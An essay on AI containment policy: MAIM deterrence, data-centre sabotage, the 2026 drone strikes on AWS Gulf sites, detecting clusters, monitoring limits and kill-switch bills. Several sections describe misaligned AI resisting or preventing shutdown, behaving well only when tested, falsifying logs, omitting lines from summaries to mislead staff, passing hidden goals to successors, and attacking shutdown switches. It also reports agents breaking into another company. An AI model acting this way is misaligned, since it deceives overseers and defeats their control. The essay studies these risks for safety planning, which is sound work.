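If states cannot agree to stop, they might frighten one another into holding back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could destroy the other in return. Their argument rests on five premises:

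1. A state that builds superintelligent AI alone endangers all others. If it keeps control, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI may harm everyone.
2. Rivals can find out about such a project in time, through spies, hackers and satellites.
3. They can disable it, by corrupting a training run, attacking the power supply or, in the last resort, bombing the data centre.
4. They would rather do this and risk retaliation than let the project succeed.
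5. Leaders know all this, so they do not try to race ahead alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they suggest clear warnings about which actions would provoke which responses, and data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Their scheme uses attack as a penalty, which they hope nobody has to impose.

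Critics accept the danger in the first premise more readily than the claim that rivals would see it coming. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough or wrongly conclude that one had happened. Automated research makes this problem worse because a data center campus looks the same from above whether its chips serve customers or run AI researchers, and the decisive step might be a better algorithm on machines that have been there for years.

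Barnett and Scher point out that sabotage also requires a project's security to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, who might steal the model, but not so strong that it keeps out rival states, which need to watch and disrupt the project. That is roughly level 3 on the RAND scale of model-weight security. Developers are trying to reach levels 4 and 5 to prevent theft, and each improvement would make hacking a less credible threat and leave rivals with cruder methods.

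Those methods could start a war. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that AI development has no equivalent moment. A state would have to choose when to attack during a gradual process, and the victim might see the attack as an unprovoked strike on a company. If China bombed New Carlisle, the United States would be very unlikely to treat it as a measured response to a training run.

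An attacker also has to destroy enough of the right sites. The five largest have 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, about an eighth of the world's total if Epoch AI has correctly estimated how much its database misses. A state that expects attacks can bury its data centres or keep their location secret. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger secret programme to enrich uranium. Sabotaging one huge training run might work well, but a state could respond by dividing its research among sites that are harder to find.

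Sabotage might be enough for MAIM to work even if it only delays projects. Repeated delays might persuade a government that racing is pointless, and might give countries time to negotiate a treaty. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. An AI developer could recover from a similar attack even faster by restarting from a checkpoint, unless the attackers had also corrupted the checkpoints without being noticed.

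### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon reported structural damage, a loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Banking and payment services failed, according to Kahn (2026).

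Amazon's cloud divides each region into separate groups of data centres, called availability zones, so that one can take over if another fails. The attack knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the usual backup plans. Iran hit Amazon's sites in the two countries again during the war.

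More than six months later, on 15 September, Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE (Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). It was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening. Customers' work was interrupted for much less time. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Data that existed only in the ruined zones was lost.

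An attack can therefore close a building for half a year or more, but a developer that keeps its weights and code elsewhere can continue if it has enough spare chips. Spare chips may be hard to find after an attack on a very large campus. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, and there is no sign that they meant to slow AI research. Since Iran and the US were already at war, the attacks are also weak evidence of how a government would respond to a strike in peacetime.

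### Speed, coverage and mistakes

| Method | Time to take effect | What it reaches | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Years to install, then hours or days | Chips with the switch | Authority issues new licences; other work has stopped meanwhile |
| Treaty | Years to negotiate, then perhaps days at monitored sites | Registered chips in member states | Members lift the halt, if they can agree to |
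| Hacking | Weeks or months to prepare, then minutes | Systems the attacker can break into | Developer restarts from a checkpoint, and its government may retaliate |
| Military attack | Hours or days after the order | Sites the attacker can find and hit | Months or years of rebuilding, deaths, perhaps war |

Hacking and military force are the only methods available now, and the most likely to provoke retaliation. Chip licences and a treaty would be much better at keeping research stopped for years. They would work best together, because the treaty would decide who signs the licences and the licences would make cheating harder. Neither would be ready for several years, but METR saw no obvious bottleneck to faster AI research within the next year.

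A mistake with a licence or a treaty mostly wastes time and money, so governments could reasonably use either on uncertain evidence. A military attack needs much better evidence, the kind a foreign government is least likely to have. In July 2026 OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had broken into another company, even though it had the logs. A rival's intelligence service would have to judge from outside whether a model was dangerous, where all its copies were and whether the developer was already stopping it.

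## Does dependence on large data centres make a misaligned AI containable?

The hardware that AI research needs is the main reason to think people could contain a misaligned AI. Model weights are easy to copy and hide, but a gigawatt campus is not. The argument has five premises:

1. Research at the frontier of AI needs large clusters of chips.
2. Governments or companies can find those clusters.
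3. Someone can reach each cluster and shut it down.
4. That party will recognise the danger in time.
5. It will act, and the halt will last.

If all five are true, people can contain a misaligned automated researcher. Each is plausible by itself, but the argument fails if any one is false. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 59%.

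### Does dangerous research need large clusters?

Few organisations can keep up with the fivefold yearly growth in the computing used to train the leading models, and better algorithms may help the rest less than people assume. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of past gains in training efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more in larger training runs, so they favoured the developers with the most chips.

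A model could be dangerous without being a frontier model, which makes containment harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range, 2 to 6. By the earlier calculation, a cluster of 2,000 H100s would take 20 years to repeat Grok 4's training. To produce an equally good model in 100 days, its owner would need methods about 73 times as efficient.

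| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 2,000 H100s could match Grok 4 in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.2 |
| 3-fold | 3.9 |
| 6-fold | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.0 |

It would take longer if efficiency gains mostly favour large runs. Meanwhile, after 3.9 years of fivefold annual growth, the leading training runs would use about 500 times as much computing as they do now. A small project would therefore stay far behind, which is reassuring only if models that far behind are harmless.

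By the earlier figures, a copy of a model can run on 80 chips or fewer, so lacking a large cluster would limit an escaped model's ability to develop better AI more than its ability to act. Whether it could improve itself substantially on a few chips depends on how much software progress requires computing power, which is still disputed.

### Can anyone find the clusters?

A campus like New Carlisle is easy to find, but smaller sites are harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that detection starts to fail below about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can find most sites above that size because their cooling towers look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

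The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption of five AI researchers per H100-equivalent, with every chip running them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite would see | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 5,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 500 |

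Sales records can fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million untraced. They also think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but can't rule out that one could be hidden.

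A determined state could hide a data centre better than an ordinary company could. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concedes that inspectors would struggle to find a data centre that was underwater, or one that was otherwise well hidden and had strong security. But a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, so inspectors might find it through its suppliers.

Training a frontier model therefore does depend on large data centres, but it is doubtful that running an escaped copy would. That matters less at the start, because a misaligned model first runs on machines whose location its developer knows.

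### Can someone reach them?

Concentrating chips in one facility makes it simple to shut them down as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the facility's operator can cut power to all of them from one point, even if nobody can tell what the chips are computing.

Shutting down a data centre does not help if the model is running somewhere else. Barnett and colleagues say an emergency shutdown would require tools for tracing a rogue AI to particular hardware. They also suggest measures to stop the AI from spreading, including publicity campaigns to persuade people not to help it.

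Turning off the model also does not stop jobs it has started elsewhere or undo what it has already done. Access to the machines is therefore enough to contain the model only while it and its work are still in places its developer controls.

### Will anyone recognise the danger in time?

A developer has much better evidence about its own model than any outsider does, because it has the model's logs and monitors. Automatic limits can also stop the model before anyone understands what went wrong.

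But people can read only a tiny part of that evidence. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second. They would write about 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read full-time. At the 50 tokens a second assumed earlier, the ratio would still be about 500.

Developers therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Lermen argues that this is circular, because the monitor must also be aligned, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. A monitor built from the same model may have the same flaw, while a weaker one could miss what a more capable model was doing.

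Monitoring could also get harder. Many monitors read a model's reasoning, which is useful only while the model reasons in words. Researchers have already trained models to do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead. Automated researchers might adopt such methods for efficiency, even if they did not intend to hide anything.

Good behaviour in tests is not strong evidence either, because models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while tools that examined its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed that activity, misaligned behaviour rose modestly. However, the tests also show that developers can sometimes detect what a model does not write down.

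People are a further weakness. Staff who watch a reliable automated process tend to check it less and less, and false alarms make them more complacent. Even when an alarm is correct, staff may learn only that something is wrong, not how to fix it.

The total delay in stopping a system also matters more as research speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, illustrates this by supposing that the last century had happened ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers might help people keep up, but they could be the same systems that people need to stop.

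### Will anyone act, and will the halt last?

A decision-maker who cared only about expected losses would halt a system if

probability that it is dangerous × harm avoided > cost of the halt.

Suppose that a misaligned model could do $1 trillion of harm, an invented figure. Leaving New Carlisle idle for two weeks would cost about $550 million by the earlier estimate, so a halt would be worthwhile if the chance of that harm were above 0.055%, or about 1 in 1,800. If the same model also ran payments, deliveries and hospital records, and stopping it would cost $100 billion, the chance would have to exceed 10%. Evidence of a 1% chance would easily justify a halt in the first case, but not in the second.

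Shutting down an AI system would become more disruptive as businesses adopted it, whatever the system's goals. A misaligned system that could plan ahead would therefore have a reason to behave well until many people depended on it. Dependence would also increase the harm such a system could do, so it should weaken the case for a shutdown less than the disruption alone would suggest. But the disruption would be obvious and immediate, while the harm prevented would be uncertain, so managers might give the disruption too much weight.

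*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, yet have no workable way to operate without it. Backup systems and staff who still know how to do the work make a halt less disruptive, but a developer or customer will have them in an emergency only if it prepared them beforehand.

An economy can also come to depend on the industry's growth. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* calls data centre construction the main source of American growth, and warns that bans could put many people out of work and damage their retirement savings. A long halt to research might have a similar effect, because companies are building many of these sites expecting better models. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, perhaps with persuasive AI.

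American voters seem more willing to accept such costs than this suggests. In a Gallup poll in May 2026, 71% opposed data centres in their area. New York suspended construction in July and Texas in August. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Republicans and AI executives as panicking over the opposition. In a September poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, half of American adults said AI development should pause.

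However, much of the opposition to data centres is about water and electricity bills, and a construction ban leaves existing sites running. Voters who oppose a new data centre might object much more if their bank stopped working. The polls suggest that a government could halt research without serious political damage, especially if it left commercial services alone, but they are weak evidence of how voters would react if it shut down a model that those services use.

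Keeping a model stopped is a separate problem, because outsiders cannot easily confirm that a developer has deleted it. Barnett points out that ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves many checkpoints, and the weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. Inspectors would probably have to keep watching the developer's chips after the developer said the model was gone.

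### What misalignment changes

A misaligned model that can plan and knows people are looking for it might adapt to their search, unlike a fault in an ordinary machine.

| Stage | Accident | Misaligned system that plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Logs may be incomplete, but nothing is falsifying them | The system may alter logs or behave well in tests |
| Decision | Staff argue over the evidence they have | The system may influence them through its advice and summaries |
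| After shutdown | Staff fix the fault and restart | Flaws may survive in models that the system helped build |

The premises about detection and action are therefore linked, because a model that hid its behaviour would leave less evidence of danger to justify an expensive halt. If managers asked it to summarise an alarming log, it might only need to leave out a few lines.

A misaligned AI could affect the models that succeed it, which has no close equivalent in an ordinary accident. *RSI Control* (2026) finds that leading models, when instructed to sabotage a successor's training, can pass on hidden goals or a better ability to hide reasoning, and warns that the damage could compound over generations. *AI Integrity* (2026) explains that planted behaviour can also stay dormant during tests and appear only in certain conditions after release.

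Shutting down the original model would not repair any of this. If a developer discovered the problem six generations later, it would have to suspect all six models, along with any monitors, tests and training data they had helped make. The safest repair would be to retrain from a model made before the misaligned one was involved, which would require old checkpoints and reliable records of which model had worked on what. Lermen is more worried that a strongly superhuman system could prevent people from reverting, retraining or pausing.

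In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) doubts that the case for expecting an AI to resist shutdown is as strong as its supporters think. The usual theoretical argument is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that many goals would suffer in a catastrophe. Concluding that such a system would still resist shutdown requires further assumptions about what it values and how strongly.

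Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, no serious harm depended on whether the model shut down. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to 2% or less in two of the three most resistant models, leaving Grok 4 as the main exception. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

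These are good objections to the claim that a dangerous AI would probably resist. They give less support to the claim that people could contain one, which requires some confidence that it would not resist or that its resistance would fail. Experiments with models that openly ignore an instruction are also weak evidence about a model that complies until it has a better opportunity. The July attack is more reassuring, because OpenAI's staff could still shut down agents that had gained administrator control of a cluster.

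### Shutdown mechanisms as targets

Requiring developers to have a shutdown mechanism ready would make action more likely. But CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls such a mechanism a backdoor that attackers could use too. Banks, power grids and water systems increasingly use AI agents, so anyone who seized the switch could disrupt them all. The article also predicts that foreign governments would distrust American AI that could be turned off remotely.

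Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. A researcher found a serious flaw the next year, but it mainly let users evade the government's access and did not let strangers listen in. A case from Greece fits the argument better. In 2004 and 2005, intruders activated the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's equipment and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

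A central mechanism can also do damage by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. A mistaken shutdown of a widely used model could have similar effects.

Supporters answer that not having a working switch is the greater danger. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) notes that no rule requires developers to be able to intervene when a model misbehaves. In it, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects customers to prefer agents that their developers can stop.

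Under Lieu's bill, the government would have to consider requiring graduated measures short of a full shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the shutdown powers before its session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

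Comparing the bill to a backdoor overstates the risk it would add. Anthropic could already withdraw Fable 5 from every customer within hours, and under the bill the government would send its order to the company, not control the systems directly. An attacker who broke into a developer's systems today might find the same controls. The risk would grow if a law led companies to build a single command that quickly stopped everything, or if governments held keys that worked on every chip.

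A misaligned AI might also attack such a mechanism, either by disabling the switch for its own model or by triggering the switch for the models that monitor it. Developers could reduce both risks by separating the controls for research from those for customer services. The research switch could then be quick and easy to use, while the switch for services could require several people and a working backup.

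### Few sites or many?

Barnett recommends keeping AI chips concentrated in large, trackable data centres. Governments could limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from these centres instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip supply chains across democratic countries, because whoever controlled superintelligent AI might use it to take power over everyone else. A company that owned most of the world's computing power could also threaten to withhold it from a government that wanted to regulate the company.

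Both could get part of what they want, since one mainly worries about small, untracked buyers and the other about how few parties are in control. Twenty large campuses in several democracies would be easy to find, and no single owner would control them all. But each additional government would make a worldwide halt harder to agree on.

Security also depends on the number of sites. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1% chance a year of falling under the control of an attacker or a misaligned model, independently of the others. If all the computing is at one site, the chance of losing all of it is 1% a year. If it is divided equally among 20 sites, the chance of losing at least one rises to 18%, but each loss affects only a twentieth of the total.

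Spreading computing across many sites limits the damage when an attacker wants computing capacity. It increases the risk when the attacker wants the weights, because every site that runs the model on its own has a complete copy, so breaching one site is enough to steal them. For containment, it would make sense to keep the most capable unreleased models at very few sites and let older models run more widely.

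That would leave the owners of those few sites holding the most powerful systems. A government could limit their power by requiring several independent parties to approve any large use of those systems. As with shared chip licences, however, any one party could then block legitimate research.
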